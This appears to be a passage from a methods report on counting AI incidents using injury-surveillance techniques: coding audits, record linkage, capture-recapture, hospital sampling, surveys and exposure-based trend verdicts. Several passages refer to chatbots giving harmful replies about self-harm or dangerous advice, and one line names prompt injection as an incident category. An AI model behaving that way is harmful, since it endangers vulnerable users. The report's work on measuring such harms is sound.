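The second row uses the share of assaults found in North Carolina and keeps the coders' error rates the same. The second formula still works, but the first now overestimates by 23% because predictive values depend on how common assaults are.

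The third row also uses North Carolina's error rates. Snyder and colleagues matched ambulance records to 3,401 emergency department visits and found that the departments had correctly coded only 18.2% of assaults. With coding this poor, the second formula gives 106, which is further from the true figure than the uncorrected 130. The first formula does well only by luck, because it can't give an answer below 437 however the visits are coded.

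The 18.2% figure isn't fully comparable with the three hospitals' 66.3%, because a quarter of the North Carolina visits had no firearm cause code, and Miller and colleagues looked only at cases that had one. If the missing codes were spread evenly across intents, sensitivity among the coded visits would still be only about 24%.

To correct a count for coding errors, an analyst needs an audit of the same data rather than a published average. *Validity and reliability International Classification of Diseases-10 codes* (Paleczny, Osagie and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 27 studies of ICD-10 injury codes and found a mean sensitivity of 61.6%, a mean positive predictive value of 74.9% and a mean Cohen's kappa of 0.672. But mean sensitivity ranged from 35.5% for self-harm to 96.0% for hand and wrist injuries, and sensitivity for self-harm was 89.5% in the firearm study. The review's averages also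 give small and large studies equal weight, and combine codes for causes with codes for damage to the body. They are still a fair benchmark for how well ordinary injury coding works.

AI researchers have tried this kind of correction. For *Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)*, a reviewer labelled 1,200 incidents from their text alone, then saw how three language models had labelled them and made a final decision. The models' positive predictive value ranged from 93% for two categories, including prompt injection (hidden or malicious instructions that hijack a model), to 13% for attacks on the databases that language models search. A statistical model then used the error rates to adjust the number of incidents in each category.

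The adjustment depends on an audit that had gaps. None of the checks of positive predictive value covered the 342 incidents from AIAAIC, the independent repository of AI harms. For most categories, nobody had measured sensitivity among those incidents either, so the researchers assumed it was about 1%. Under that assumption, each incident the models found could represent about a hundred. One category was checked only once, so its positive predictive value could be anywhere between 3% and 78%.

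In a further test in the same work, the baseline classifier never used the label "out of scope", although about 38% of the hand-labelled incidents belonged there. Its sensitivity for that label was therefore zero, so a correction that divides by sensitivity can't recover the missing cases.

### From double annotation to language models

CSET at Georgetown did the most careful human coding of AI incidents. According to the AI Incident Database, two annotators classified each incident independently. Colleagues then reviewed the results, and the team checked a random selection before publication. CSET coded nearly 300 incidents this way from June 2022 until it stopped in June 2024.

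The AI Incident Database also has a separate page for the first annotator's labels. If the second annotator's labels are available too, anyone could calculate how often the two agreed on each field and see which definitions need work. They couldn't do this from the final labels alone, because the review has already settled the disagreements.

Language models now do most of this work. Mengesha and colleagues tested their model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, as an additional rater alongside three or four people. It judged whether an incident involved the right kind of system or conversation, and whether the harm in question had occurred. The table gives the average kappa between pairs of raters.

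| | Model and human | Two humans |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomous vehicles: both conditions met | 0.69 | 0.56 |
| – right kind of vehicle | 0.77 | 0.67 |
| – injury or damage occurred | 0.51 | 0.80 |
| Chatbots and self-harm: both conditions met | 0.81 | 0.68 |
| – right kind of conversation | 0.41 | 0.51 |
| – harmful reply occurred | 0.83 | 0.87 |

On the combined decision, the model agreed with people more than people agreed with each other. But it did much worse on whether a vehicle had caused injury or damage, the question a safety regulator would care about most, and an audit of the combined decision alone would have missed this.

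Mengesha and colleagues call the test a sanity check because it used only three to six pairs of humans per topic and a single run of one model. They also suspect one rater may have seen the model's answers, since the two agreed perfectly on the combined decision about chatbots. Without that rater's comparison with the model, the average would fall from 0.81 to about 0.75, which is still above the human figure.

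Another problem is that the sample deliberately included many matching incidents, which are rare in the full database. Suppose 14 of 1,405 incidents match a question. A model that finds 13 of them and wrongly accepts just 2% of the rest would return 41 incidents, of which 28 are wrong. Kappa on a balanced sample could be high even if most of the results from the full database were wrong.

### What the MIT tracker has published

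Users of the MIT AI Incident Tracker's charts need to know how often its language model misclassifies incidents. In *Scalable AI Incident Classification*, the tracker's creator, Mylius (2025), reported that spot-checks suggested the model's severity rating was one or two points away from a human's for about 20% of incidents. An earlier version of the tracker's main page, MIT AI Risk Repository's *How is AI harming us?*, said that a systematic validation study was not yet complete.

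The fullest published test is a pilot in MIT AI Risk Repository's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026). Two reviewers with backgrounds in AI research classified ten incidents, then discussed their differences to reach a consensus. The team compared eight language models' classifications with that consensus. Before the discussion, the reviewers' agreement on severity was only 0.31, on a version of kappa that penalises large disagreements more than small ones, so a model can match that level of agreement and still judge severity poorly.

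The comparison also favours the models somewhat. The human figure comes from comparing two reviewers, who each made errors, while the models were compared with a consensus from which discussion had removed some of those errors. Comparing each model with each reviewer separately would be fairer.

The models did worst at assigning risk levels under the EU AI Act, where four of the eight agreed with the consensus less than they would have by chance. The team had Claude Opus 4.6 study the disagreements and suggest clearer instructions. With those instructions, the same model matched or exceeded the human baseline on all five taxonomies, but it was tested on the same ten incidents the team had used to improve them. The sample was also so small that a model categorizing eight of the ten incidents correctly could have a true accuracy anywhere from about 49% to 94%.

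The pilot also measured consistency by running each model three times on the same incidents. On average, Opus 4.6 gave the same rating 94% of the time and Haiku 4.5 did so 69% of the time. But a coder can give the same wrong answer every time, as the hospital coders often did with assaults.

The team plans a larger study and will set aside some human-reviewed incidents for testing. MIT says an article supporting its claim of expert-level agreement is forthcoming. The pilot makes that claim plausible, but it is far too small to provide error rates for correcting the tracker's counts. The MIT labels on the AI Incident Database's site need the same caution because, according to the site, Mylius's work generated them automatically.

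### Machine coding of Canadian injuries

Injury agencies have far more human-coded records to test machines on. Canada's hospital injury programme collects short accounts from patients or their families, which staff then code. By 2019 the coding was about two years behind. Mukhi, McFaull and colleagues (2025), in *Application of Machine Learning to Auto-Code Injury Data in the e-CHIRPP System*, trained a neural network on 80% of the coded records from 2011 to 2017 and tested it on the rest. The full set had 976,249 cases before they removed draft records. The figures here also leave out missing and unknown values.

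| Field | Possible codes | Agreement with human codes |
|---|---|---|
| Intent | 8 | 99.2% |
| Indoors or outdoors | 3 | 95.4% |
| Location | 57 | 87.4% |
| Direct cause | 861 | 79.1% |
| Second contributing factor | 861 | 53.0% |

The 99.2% accuracy for intent can hide poor performance on the rarer codes, because a single code covers more than 90% of cases. Suppose that 200 of 10,000 injuries are intentional. An accuracy of 99.2% allows 80 errors, and if all 80 are missed intentional injuries, the machine's sensitivity for intentional injuries is only 60%. Mukhi and colleagues acknowledge this problem and suggest training the machine on a more balanced set of records.

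They also found inconsistencies in the human codes. Some coders had treated a building's entrance as indoors and others as outdoors, so the machine had no consistent rule to learn. More data didn't help much, and it wouldn't fix an error that the coders made consistently. A machine that exactly reproduced the three hospitals' firearm codes would score 100% against them but still miss a third of the assaults.

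The Canadian system can now select random cases for people to check, and it can also flag cases that the machine coded with low confidence. AI databases should copy both features. The flags help people find the hard cases, but only a random sample can reveal errors in cases coded with high confidence.

A hospital in the same programme uses machines for a narrower job, picking out the visits that belong in the injury system. Singh, Celik and colleagues (2025), in *AI-Driven Injury Reporting in Pediatric Emergency Departments*, trained models to do this so that a person has to read only about 17% of the charts. They set the threshold to find 90% of the injuries, which would leave roughly 220 injuries among the 11,000 or so unread charts in their test set of 13,548 visits. They warn that the models will need retraining as new products, such as hoverboards, cause new kinds of injury.

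This division of work would suit AI incident databases, where software could discard irrelevant news and people could code what remains. Someone should also read a sample of what the software discards. At the Toronto hospital's rates, 500 randomly chosen discarded charts would contain about ten missed injuries, enough to notice a pattern.

### How to audit an AI incident database

An audit doesn't require recoding the whole database. These steps combine the better practices above:

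1. Sort the records by the code they already have and draw a random sample from each group. Include the residual categories and anything that software filtered out. Rare categories need a larger share of the sample than of the database.
2. Have two people code each record from the original reports, with the manual beside them. They shouldn't see the existing code, any model's answer or each other's work.
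3. Calculate their agreement separately for each field before they discuss anything. Then settle the differences, rewrite any unclear rules and recheck the records that the new wording affects.
4. Build an error table for each field, with the existing codes in the columns and the agreed codes in the rows. Weight each record by the number of records it represents.
5. Publish the error tables alongside the original counts and the corrected ones, with ranges. Leave the codes on individual records alone unless someone has reviewed that record.

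If a language model does the routine coding, its developers should not test it on the same audited records they used to improve the prompt. The database also needs a new audit whenever the model, the sources or the coding rules change.

The weighting in step 4 is easy to get wrong. Suppose a database has 1,500 incidents, and its coders have marked 300 as involving physical injury. Auditors check 100 of those and find that 80 really do. They also check 100 of the other 1,200 and find 10 injuries that the coders missed. The corrected total is

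$$300 \times 0.80 + 1{,}200 \times 0.10 = 360$$

The coders correctly marked about 240 of these 360 injuries, so their sensitivity is 67%. Without the weights, the estimate would be 80 out of 90, or 89%, because the sample contains a third of the records marked as injuries but only a twelfth of the rest.

The 95% range for the corrected total runs from about 286 to 434, so the original 300 could still be right. Most of the uncertainty comes from the larger group. If 400 of those records were checked instead of 100, and the error rate stayed the same, the range would narrow to about 318 to 402. At five minutes per record, two people could each code all 500 in about 42 hours.

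## Estimating what was never reported

Auditing a database can correct its codes, but it can't add events that nobody reported. Road safety researchers can estimate how many injuries are missing from police records by comparing them with hospital records, which include many people whom the police never hear about. *Vehicle-related injuries in and around a medium sized Swedish City* (Björnstig, Bylund and Björnstig, 2017) made this comparison for the area around Umeå in 2013. One hospital and its clinic treat acute injuries there, and staff ask patients how they got hurt. The hospital's database misses fewer than 5% of people injured by moving vehicles. It contained 767 people injured in public traffic areas, while the police had recorded 232, or 30%.

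### Uneven reporting

The police had recorded 148 of the 242 injured car occupants (61%) but only 33 of the 420 injured cyclists (8%). Cyclists, who made up 55% of the people injured in traffic, therefore made up 14% of the people in police records.

Severity doesn't explain the difference. Among everyone the hospital treated after a vehicle injury, a third of the cyclists had more than minor injuries, compared with 9% of the car occupants. But only 29 of the 580 cyclists had collided with a car or other four-wheeled motor vehicle, while 88 blamed an icy road, and someone who slips on ice has little reason to call the police.

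Uneven reporting can reverse a trend. Suppose injuries to car occupants fall by 100 and injuries to cyclists rise by 300, and the police record the same share of each group's injuries as they did before.

| | Change in injuries | Share recorded | Change in police count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car occupants | −100 | 61% | −61 |
| Cyclists | +300 | 8% | +24 |
| Total | +200 | | −37 |

Police figures would improve even though 200 more people got hurt. If the police had recorded 30% of both groups, their count would have risen by 60, which understates the increase but gets its direction right. Uneven reporting therefore distorts a trend more than a low reporting rate does.

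Correcting for the overall recording rate would make the error worse. The police recorded about one in 3.3 injuries in 2013, so multiplying the change in their count by 3.3 would turn a false fall of 37 into a false fall of about 122. The overall rate would also have dropped from 30% to 20%, even though the police had not changed how they record injuries. Analysts have to correct each group separately. An AI incident database would have the same problem if harm shifted from robotaxi crashes, which operators have to report, to private conversations with chatbots.

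Oslo has very similar reporting rates. Elvik (2019), in *A Transport Policy Whose Injury Impacts May Go Unnoticed*, reports that the police recorded 125 of 1,673 cyclists injured in traffic (7.5%), 106 of 200 pedestrians injured in traffic crashes (53%) and roughly half of injured car occupants. He then modelled the effect of replacing 10% of car travel with walking, cycling and public transport. In one of his four scenarios, recorded injuries fall slightly while real injuries rise. In all four, official statistics would show at most about 2% of the real change. The exact modelled figures depend on his assumption that cycling and walking become safer per person as more people do them, but the reporting rates come from actual counts.

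In one year, Oslo's emergency clinic also treated 4,804 pedestrians who had fallen in traffic areas without a collision. Norwegian road statistics exclude these people by definition, so even perfect police reporting wouldn't include them.

In the United States, NHTSA's *National Telephone Survey of Reported and Unreported Motor Vehicle Crashes*, finished in 2010, estimated that about 30% of crashes never reach the police. A 1981 survey had put the figure at 47%. Most of the crashes in both surveys damaged only property, so neither percentage is a good correction factor for injuries. *Injury and fatality risks for child pedestrians and cyclists on public roads* (Swedler, Ali and colleagues, 2024) compared federal police-based data with hospital data and found that the police figures were about 16% too low for nonfatal pedestrian injuries and 37% too low for cyclists. The gap for cyclists is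 much smaller than in Umeå, probably because the federal data cover only crashes involving motor vehicles.

National totals also suggest a large shortfall in police-reported injuries. Blincoe, Miller and colleagues (2023), in *The Economic and Societal Impact of Motor Vehicle Crashes, 2019 (Revised)*, estimate that crashes injured 4.5 million people in 2019, including those in crashes not reported to police. NHTSA's *Police-Reported Motor Vehicle Traffic Crashes in 2018* (2020) gives 2.71 million for 2018. The years and methods differ, so the gap is only a rough guide to the shortfall.

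Reporting can also vary by neighbourhood. Streetsblog California's *Why U.S. Car Crash Reporting Is Broken* (2021) describes a study of Washington, D.C., where police failed to record as many as 30% of emergency calls about drivers hitting pedestrians, cyclists and other road users. This happened most often in Black and brown neighbourhoods, so a map of police data would make those neighbourhoods look safer than they are.

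### Linking records

Record linkage means finding the records in different databases that describe the same person or event. It gives a count of distinct cases and shows how many each database missed. Without it, analysts can't safely add sources together. Pérez, Santamariña-Rubio and colleagues (2026), in *The Barcelona Injury Surveillance System (BISS) for Safer Cities*, report 123,420 emergency department episodes and 18,749 hospital admissions for injuries in 2024. A patient admitted from the emergency department may be in both databases, but they share no personal identifier for matching the records, so the number of separate episodes could be anywhere from about 123,000 to 142,000.

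New Zealand has better identifiers. Tin Tin, Woodward and Ameratunga (2013), in *Completeness and accuracy of crash outcome data in a cohort of cyclists*, followed 2,590 cyclists, most of them recruited from a mass cycling event. With the cyclists' consent, agencies searched insurance, hospital, death and police records for them by name, sex, date of birth and address. The researchers treated a cyclist's records as the same crash if they were dated no more than two days apart.

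Of the 120 collisions with motor vehicles that were found, the insurance claims included 110, the police reports 42 and the hospital records 28. Only 18 were in all three. A legal duty to report does not guarantee good coverage. New Zealand law requires people to report injury crashes with motor vehicles on public roads to the police, yet the police had records of only 35% of these collisions.

### Estimating the total from two lists

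Linkage can't find cases that are missing from every list. Capture-recapture estimates how many such cases there are from the overlap between lists. Biologists developed it to count animals. They catch some, mark and release them, and later check what share of a new catch is marked.

If a hospital has a list of *n*₁ injured people, the police have a list of *n*₂, and *m* people are on both, the estimated total is

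$$N = \frac{n_1 \times n_2}{m}$$

Suppose the hospital lists 300 injured people, the police list 200, and 60 are on both lists. The hospital saw 60 of the 200 people the police know about, or 30%. If it also saw 30% of everyone else, its 300 patients are 30% of the total, so 1,000 people were injured. The two lists contain 440 different people, which leaves 560 whom neither recorded.

The method depends on four assumptions:

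- The lists are independent, so being on one doesn't make a person more or less likely to be on the other.
- The matching is correct.
- The population is closed, meaning that both lists cover the same area, period and kind of event.
- Everyone has the same chance of getting onto a given list.

Errors in the overlap have a large effect because *m* is the denominator. In this table, the two lists stay at 300 and 200 people and only the number of matches changes.

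| What happens | Matches | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|
| All assumptions hold | 60 | 1,000 |
| Police send many of the people they record to the hospital | 100 | 600 |
| The analyst wrongly matches 20 pairs of different people | 80 | 750 |
| Misspelt names hide 20 real matches | 40 | 1,500 |

An open population usually makes the estimate too high. If the hospital also treats people injured outside the police district, those patients add to *n*₁ but can never match a police record. Unequal chances of being recorded make the estimate too low when the same people, such as those in serious crashes, are likely to appear on both lists.

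### Road casualties in Mali and Malawi

Sango, Testa and colleagues (2016), in *Mortality and Morbidity of Urban Road Traffic Crashes in Africa*, applied the method to Bamako, the capital of Mali, for the first four months of 2012. They used the Chapman estimator, a version of the formula that works better with small numbers:

$$N = \frac{(n_1 + 1)(n_2 + 1)}{m + 1} - 1 = \frac{3{,}588 \times 1{,}433}{604} - 1 \approx 8{,}512$$

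Health facilities had recorded 3,587 casualties and the police 1,432, with 603 people on both lists. The estimated total has a 95% range of 8,041 to 8,982. Health facilities had recorded an estimated 42% of casualties and the police 17%, and nearly half were on neither list. The two lists covered deaths much better. The police had recorded 57 deaths and health facilities 54, with 31 on both lists. This gives an estimated total of 99 deaths, of which the police had recorded 58%.

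A computer found 400 of the 603 matches by comparing details such as names, ages and crash times, and the researchers found the other 203 by checking the remaining records by hand. If they had stopped after the automatic step, their estimate would have been about 50% higher, at about 12,800.

The lists also weren't independent, because the police influence where casualties go for treatment. Sango and colleagues tested for dependence by dividing casualties into groups, estimating each group's total and adding the totals. Most groupings gave results close to the original estimate. Grouping people by the facility they first went to gave 10,322, about a fifth more, but 17% of police records didn't name a facility. They conclude that dependence had a limited effect.

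The matching rules mattered even more for road deaths in the Lilongwe district of Malawi. *Under-Reporting of Road Traffic Mortality in Developing Countries* (Samuel, Sankhulani and colleagues, 2012) used a year of records from 2008–09, in which a hospital recorded 97 deaths and the police recorded 143. Matching 36 deaths between the two sets of records gave an estimated total of 380, with a 95% range of 298 to 463.

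Two records matched if they had the same sex, type of road user and place, with ages within five years and times within three hours. Samuel and colleagues allowed one of these details to be missing because 46 of the hospital records had no age, many of them for people who had arrived dead and unidentified. When the researchers required ages to match, the estimated death rate more than doubled, which implies at least 850 deaths. The published range of 298 to 463 doesn't include this uncertainty, because it covers only chance variation under one set of matching rules. The looser rules seem more reasonable, since the strict ones ruled out matches for nearly half of the hospital's deaths. The looser rules' estimate of 380 is also fairly close to the World Health Organization's.

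### What a third list adds

With only two lists, researchers can't test whether the lists are independent, because a large overlap could mean either good coverage or dependence. A third list lets them check whether cases on one list are unusually likely to be on another, and adjust for it. In their study of New Zealand cyclists, Tin Tin and colleagues did this by fitting several statistical models with different links between the insurance, hospital and police records, then averaging the results, with more weight on the models that fitted better.

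An estimated 477 crashes of all kinds were missing from every list, in addition to the 1,336 found, so the linked records were about 74% complete. The model that treated the lists as independent fitted much worse and gave an estimate of only about 187 missing crashes, roughly 60% lower.

Even three lists can't reveal every kind of dependence. If some crashes are so minor that no doctor, insurer or police officer hears about them, they don't affect the overlap between the lists. In the New Zealand study, "missing crashes" meant those that should have produced a record, not every fall from a bicycle.

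### Trying capture-recapture on AI incidents

Using the overlap between the AIID and AIM to estimate how many AI incidents go unrecorded would probably give too low a number. Mengesha and colleagues think the two lists probably draw on substantially overlapping sources, mostly news. An incident that gets a lot of coverage is therefore likely to be in both, and one that gets none is likely to be in neither, which makes the overlap too large.

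This example uses invented numbers to show how low the estimate could be. Of 1,000 harms, 100 are dramatic and 900 are quiet. Each database records 80% of the dramatic harms and 2% of the quiet ones, without copying from the other.

| | True harms | In each database | In both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dramatic | 100 | 80 | 64 |
| Quiet | 900 | 18 | fewer than 1 |
| Total | 1,000 | 98 | about 64 |

The formula gives about 98 × 98 / 64 = 150 harms. The two databases together contain 132 different harms, so an analyst would conclude that the databases cover 88% of the total, when they cover 13%. Estimating dramatic and quiet harms separately would work in principle, but fewer than one quiet harm would be expected to appear in both databases, so the result would be useless.

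The individual chatbot and self-harm cases from 2025, six in the AIID and three in AIM, offer a small test on real data. Mengesha and colleagues don't say how many cases appear in both databases, but the number must be between zero and three. The Chapman estimator gives a total of 6 if all three AIM cases are also in the AIID, 13 if only one is, and 27 if none are. These totals are all too low to be believable for the whole country, because platform data suggest chatbots gave harmful replies in millions of conversations that year, even if very few led to self-harm.

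Duplicates, by contrast, raise the estimate. If an analyst used the raw counts of 12 and 77 entries and found three matches, the estimate would be about 250. Estimates from AI databases can therefore be too low because the sources overlap or too high because the records contain duplicates, and these errors can't be relied on to cancel out.

Anyone who tries this should merge duplicates, apply one case definition to both lists, select incidents by the date of the harm, and wait for late records, like the one for Hanki's crash. If the cleaning is thorough, the result could serve as a cautious minimum estimate.

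### Finding more independent lists

A better second list would collect incidents independently of journalists. Regulators' files are promising where reporting is compulsory, as with NHTSA's robotaxi crash reports. Those reports cover only one kind of system, though, and their redacted dates and streets make them hard to match with incidents on the first list.

Court records can be less independent than they seem, since lawsuits like Hanki's reach the AIID through the press. A list of well-known lawsuits would mostly repeat the news, so researchers would have to search court filings directly and include those no journalist had noticed. Lists kept by campaigners often have the same weakness. The American Civil Liberties Union documented ten wrongful arrests involving face recognition through 2024, but Mengesha and colleagues point out that such cases become known through lawsuits or the press.

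Insurance claims may be the best option for physical and financial harm, because people file them to get money rather than attention. Claims covered 110 of the 120 New Zealand collisions, but New Zealand has a public scheme that pays for injuries regardless of fault. A private insurer would have data only on its own customers, and its forms might not include a question about AI.

Developers' logs could contain harms that no user ever reports, such as dangerous advice in a private conversation. But the developer decides what to search for and usually can't see what happened afterwards. Logs and claims can also overlap with the news less than chance would predict. For example, if companies settle the worst cases in exchange for silence, those cases will be in company files but not in the AIID, and the estimate will be too high.

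### Where AI incidents drop out

A database's editors can't tell from an estimated total where they are losing incidents. Mengesha and colleagues describe six stages an incident has to pass before it enters a public database.

| Stage | What has to happen | A harm that could be lost |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | Someone is able to notice the harm | A biased hiring tool rejects an applicant, who assumes that others were better qualified |
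| Attribution | Someone recognises an AI failure | Police arrest the wrong person and never mention that face recognition suggested the name |
| Recording | Someone makes a record, and it survives | A user deletes a conversation in which a chatbot gave dangerous advice |
| Disclosure and reporting | The record reaches someone who reports it | A company pays a victim to keep quiet |
| Capture | The database picks up the report | A local newspaper covers the story in a language that no contributor reads |
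| Scope | The report fits the database's definition | A study shows that a system harmed a group but identifies no individual case |

Losses compound from stage to stage. If a dramatic incident has a 95% chance of passing each of the six stages, it has a 0.95⁶, or about 74%, chance of passing them all. A quiet harm with a 50% chance at each stage has a 0.5⁶, or about 1.6%, chance. The dramatic incident is less than twice as likely to pass any one stage but about 47 times as likely to enter the database.

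Disclosure losses are visible in data on cyberattacks. Mengesha and colleagues looked at incidents at large financial firms in annual reports by the telecoms company Verizon. Confirmed data breaches made up about 87% of recorded incidents in one year and 96% in the next. Attackers are unlikely to succeed that often. Firms probably deal with most failed attacks internally and call in outside investigators only after a breach, so Verizon seldom learns of the failed attacks.

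Improving a late stage can't recover incidents lost at an earlier one. AIM's wide news coverage helps with capture but still misses the rejected job applicant. The AIID has more room to improve capture, because most of its contributors submit articles they happen to come across. Laws that require companies to report incidents mainly help with disclosure, and only for harms that the company has noticed and linked to its system.

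Collecting reports from different kinds of people can help find incidents, add detail to them and estimate how many were missed. Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, give the example of collisions between wildlife and commercial aircraft in the United States. One study estimated that 91% of these collisions reached the Federal Aviation Administration's database. Most reports came through one main system, but at least ten others contributed. Air traffic staff supplied 7% of all reports and added details to another 7% that also came from other sources. For AI, hospitals, banks, schools and consumer helplines could each see harms that the others miss. Their overlapping reports would also be better for capture-recapture than two collections of news articles.

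### Sampling hospitals

An agency can instead use sampling, choosing some places at random and collecting every relevant case there. The US Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) has done this for decades with the National Electronic Injury Surveillance System (NEISS). CPSC's *National Electronic Injury Surveillance System (NEISS)* describes a nationally representative probability sample of hospitals, from which the agency estimates how many people are injured by consumer products. According to CPSC's *Supporting Statement for Collection of Information* (2025), the agency buys an updated hospital list from the American Hospital Association every year.

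Analysts then weight each case, as in a coding audit. Suppose that a country has 400 large hospitals and 2,000 small ones, and an agency samples 20 of each. A case from a large hospital has a weight of 400/20 = 20, and one from a small hospital has a weight of 2,000/20 = 100. If the large hospitals in the sample treat 30 people for e-scooter injuries and the small ones treat 10, the national estimate is

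$$30 \times 20 + 10 \times 100 = 1{,}600$$

Three-quarters of the sampled patients went to large hospitals, but the weighted estimate is that only 600 of the 1,600 patients nationally did. The agency can calculate these weights because it knows each hospital's chance of selection. Nobody knows the chance that an AI incident will get into the news, so the AIID's records can't be weighted this way.

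Weighting also can't account for people who had no chance of being sampled. NEISS misses anyone who doesn't go to an emergency department. Similarly, enlarging the sample of police reports in NHTSA's *Motor Vehicle Crash Data Collection* would add very few cyclists who slipped on ice.

In 2025, Reuters reported that NEISS would stop collecting data on injuries such as those from car accidents and adverse drug effects because of staff cuts at the CDC (Carrier Management, 2025). In July 2026, the CPSC announced a remodelled version, NEISS-R, which it expects to be fully effective by the beginning of 2027 (CPSC, 2026). According to the American Hospital Association's *Consumer Product Safety Commission to modernize national consumer product injury database*, electronic data exchange will replace the manual coding that the agency has used since 1972.

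The new system will scan electronic health records automatically. *CPSC Announces Updated National Electronic Injury Surveillance System*, from the US law firm Foley & Lardner, says it will collect roughly 2 million records a year instead of about 400,000, from 100 hospitals across all 50 states rather than 36. The old sample also had 100 emergency departments, so national estimates may gain less precision than a fivefold increase in records would suggest. Patients at the same hospital tend to resemble each other, and much of the uncertainty comes from which hospitals are in the sample.

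The plan has met opposition over privacy. Consumer Reports' *Product Injury Data Should Be Modernized* objects to a private contractor collecting patients' names, addresses and diagnoses. Foley & Lardner report that by November two groups of Democratic lawmakers had asked the agency to suspend or pause the project. The more recent letter also raised the use of AI and the lack of public consultation. Hospitals take part voluntarily, and AHA wants participation to stay voluntary. If many refused, the sample could become less representative, since those hospitals might treat different patients from the ones that stayed.

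### Surveys and platform data for private harms

Emergency departments are a poor place to sample most AI harms, because their records seldom mention an AI system and many of the harms don't cause injuries. Mengesha and colleagues recommend surveys and data from platforms when a harm is common enough for a population survey to detect, as with nonconsensual sexual deepfakes, or when it is too private or diffuse for people to report.

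Surveys can find harms that were never publicized, but they need huge samples when the harm is rare. If a harm affects one adult in 1,000 each year, a survey of 2,000 adults would find about two cases. A margin of error of about 20% of the estimate would require around 100,000 people. Mistaken answers are an even bigger problem. If just 0.5% of unaffected people wrongly say they were harmed, about six people in 1,000 will report the harm, and five of those six will be wrong. Surveys are much better suited to common harms, and they should ask for details that let researchers check the answers.

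People also forget. Tin Tin and colleagues asked 1,456 cyclists about the previous year and compared their answers with official records. According to the records, 200 of the cyclists had been in a crash that involved medical care or the police, but 82 of those 200 didn't report one. Another 69 cyclists reported such a crash, but the researchers couldn't find it in any record. Neither source was complete enough to be the standard for checking the other.

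Surveys can also help estimate the total number of victims from a count of complaints. In 2025, the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center received about 4,400 complaints about investment fraud that mentioned AI, with losses of $632 million. A search of the AIID for deepfake investment scams affecting US residents that year found only 21 entries, though some cover many victims. Mengesha and colleagues cite research based on surveys from 2005 to 2017 suggesting that only about 4.8% of victims of mass-market consumer fraud complain to the government or a Better Business Bureau. Dividing 4,400 by 0.048 would give about 92,000 victims.

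That is probably too high for the kind of fraud in these complaints. The average loss was about $144,000, and someone who has lost that much seems more likely to complain than someone who paid for a fake diet pill. But many victims may not realise that the scammer used AI. A new survey of fraud victims could ask how much they lost, whether they complained and whether they saw signs of AI. Researchers could then calculate a separate complaint rate for each size of loss.

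For harmful chatbot replies, an auditor could sample the conversations themselves. Suppose reviewers read 10,000 randomly chosen conversations and find five with dangerous advice. The estimated rate is 5 per 10,000, with a 95% range of roughly 1.6 to 11.7. On a platform with 100 million conversations a month, that would be about 50,000 harmful conversations, with a range of roughly 16,000 to 117,000. As in a coding audit, oversampling the conversations that software has flagged would narrow the range, provided reviewers also read some unflagged ones.

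One company's data can't represent the whole market. Mengesha and colleagues had to use ChatGPT figures as a stand-in for other chatbots, and they note that role-playing services have fewer users but are popular with teenagers. A regulator could copy the hospital design by listing all chatbot services above a certain size, sampling large and small ones separately, and requiring each chosen service to provide randomly selected conversations. To avoid a privacy dispute like the one over NEISS-R, reviewers could read the conversations on the company's own systems and release only the counts.

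## Turning counts into rates and trends

Fifty thousand harmful chatbot conversations a month would be a low rate on a platform with 100 million monthly conversations and an alarming one on a platform with a million. To compare risks, an analyst divides the number of harms by a measure of exposure, and the choice of measure can determine which country, product or year looks safer.

### What to divide by

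Road agencies commonly divide deaths by the number of residents, the number of vehicles or the distance that people drive. These two invented countries each have 10 million residents:

| | Country A | Country B |
|---|---|---|
| Road deaths in a year | 600 | 400 |
| Vehicles | 8 million | 6 million |
| Distance driven | 100 billion km | 50 billion km |
| Deaths per 100,000 residents | 6.0 | 4.0 |
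| Deaths per 10,000 vehicles | 0.75 | 0.67 |
| Deaths per billion km | 6.0 | 8.0 |

Country B has fewer deaths per resident and per vehicle, but each kilometre of driving is more dangerous there. A health ministry planning trauma care needs the rate per resident, while an engineer comparing roads needs the rate per kilometre. The rate per kilometre won't improve, though, when a policy prevents deaths by reducing traffic.

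The order of two groups can also depend on the denominator in real data. In police-based estimates for the United States from 2016 to 2020, Swedler and colleagues found 7,429 injured cyclists under the age of 10 and 53,849 aged 10 to 19. The two age groups have similar populations, so the older children had far more injuries and more deaths per resident. But 1.1% of the injured younger children died, compared with 0.7% of the older ones. Neither comparison gives the risk per mile cycled. The 1.1% may be too high if parents seldom call the police about a small child's minor injury.

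Trends in AI incident rates also depend on the choice of denominator. Mengesha and colleagues estimate that the share of US jurisdictions whose police use face recognition rose from 25% in 2023 to 27% in 2024. They also cite a report that police searches on one commercial service doubled around that time. The American Civil Liberties Union documented two wrongful arrests in each of those years. The rate per jurisdiction using face recognition would have hardly changed, while the rate per search would have halved, but two cases a year are too few to support either conclusion.

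### A framework for AI trends

Mengesha and colleagues want analysts to make these choices before they look for data. Their monitoring question names a subject, an opportunity for harm, a risk event to count, and a timeframe. For example, among US conversations with chatbots (subject) in which users seek support about suicidal thoughts or self-harm (opportunity), in how many does the chatbot encourage those thoughts or fail to discourage them (risk event) per calendar year (timeframe)?

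The analyst then estimates harm and exposure separately for two periods, using the best evidence available:

1. Read the figure directly from an authoritative source, such as compulsory crash reports.
2. Combine several partial sources into an estimate.
3. Ask experts for a plausible range.
4. Abstain, if the range spans more than a factor of 100 or the experts can't agree.

Confidence in the result depends on the weaker of the two estimates. If both trends are clear enough, they lead to one of four verdicts:

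| Exposure | Harm per unit of exposure | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Rising | Rising | Escalating |
| Rising | Falling | Mitigating |
| Falling | Rising | Concentrating |
| Falling | Falling | Receding |

Otherwise the question cannot be classified. None of the verdicts depends on the absolute amount of harm, so a product can be judged "mitigating" even if it hurts more people every year.

To express uncertainty, the analyst gives each estimate a factor *u*. An estimate of 4 million with a factor of 2 has a 95% range of 2 million to 8 million. A program repeatedly draws harm (*H*) and exposure (*E*) for both periods from such ranges and calculates the change in the rate on a logarithmic scale:

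$$\Delta = \ln\frac{H_2/H_1}{E_2/E_1}$$

A negative value means that harm per unit of exposure fell. The program treats changes within about 5% as flat, and if either the rate or the exposure is flat, it labels the result unclassifiable. Oddly, if harm doubled while exposure stayed the same, the simple version of the framework would label this escalating, but the version with probabilities would mostly label it unclassifiable.

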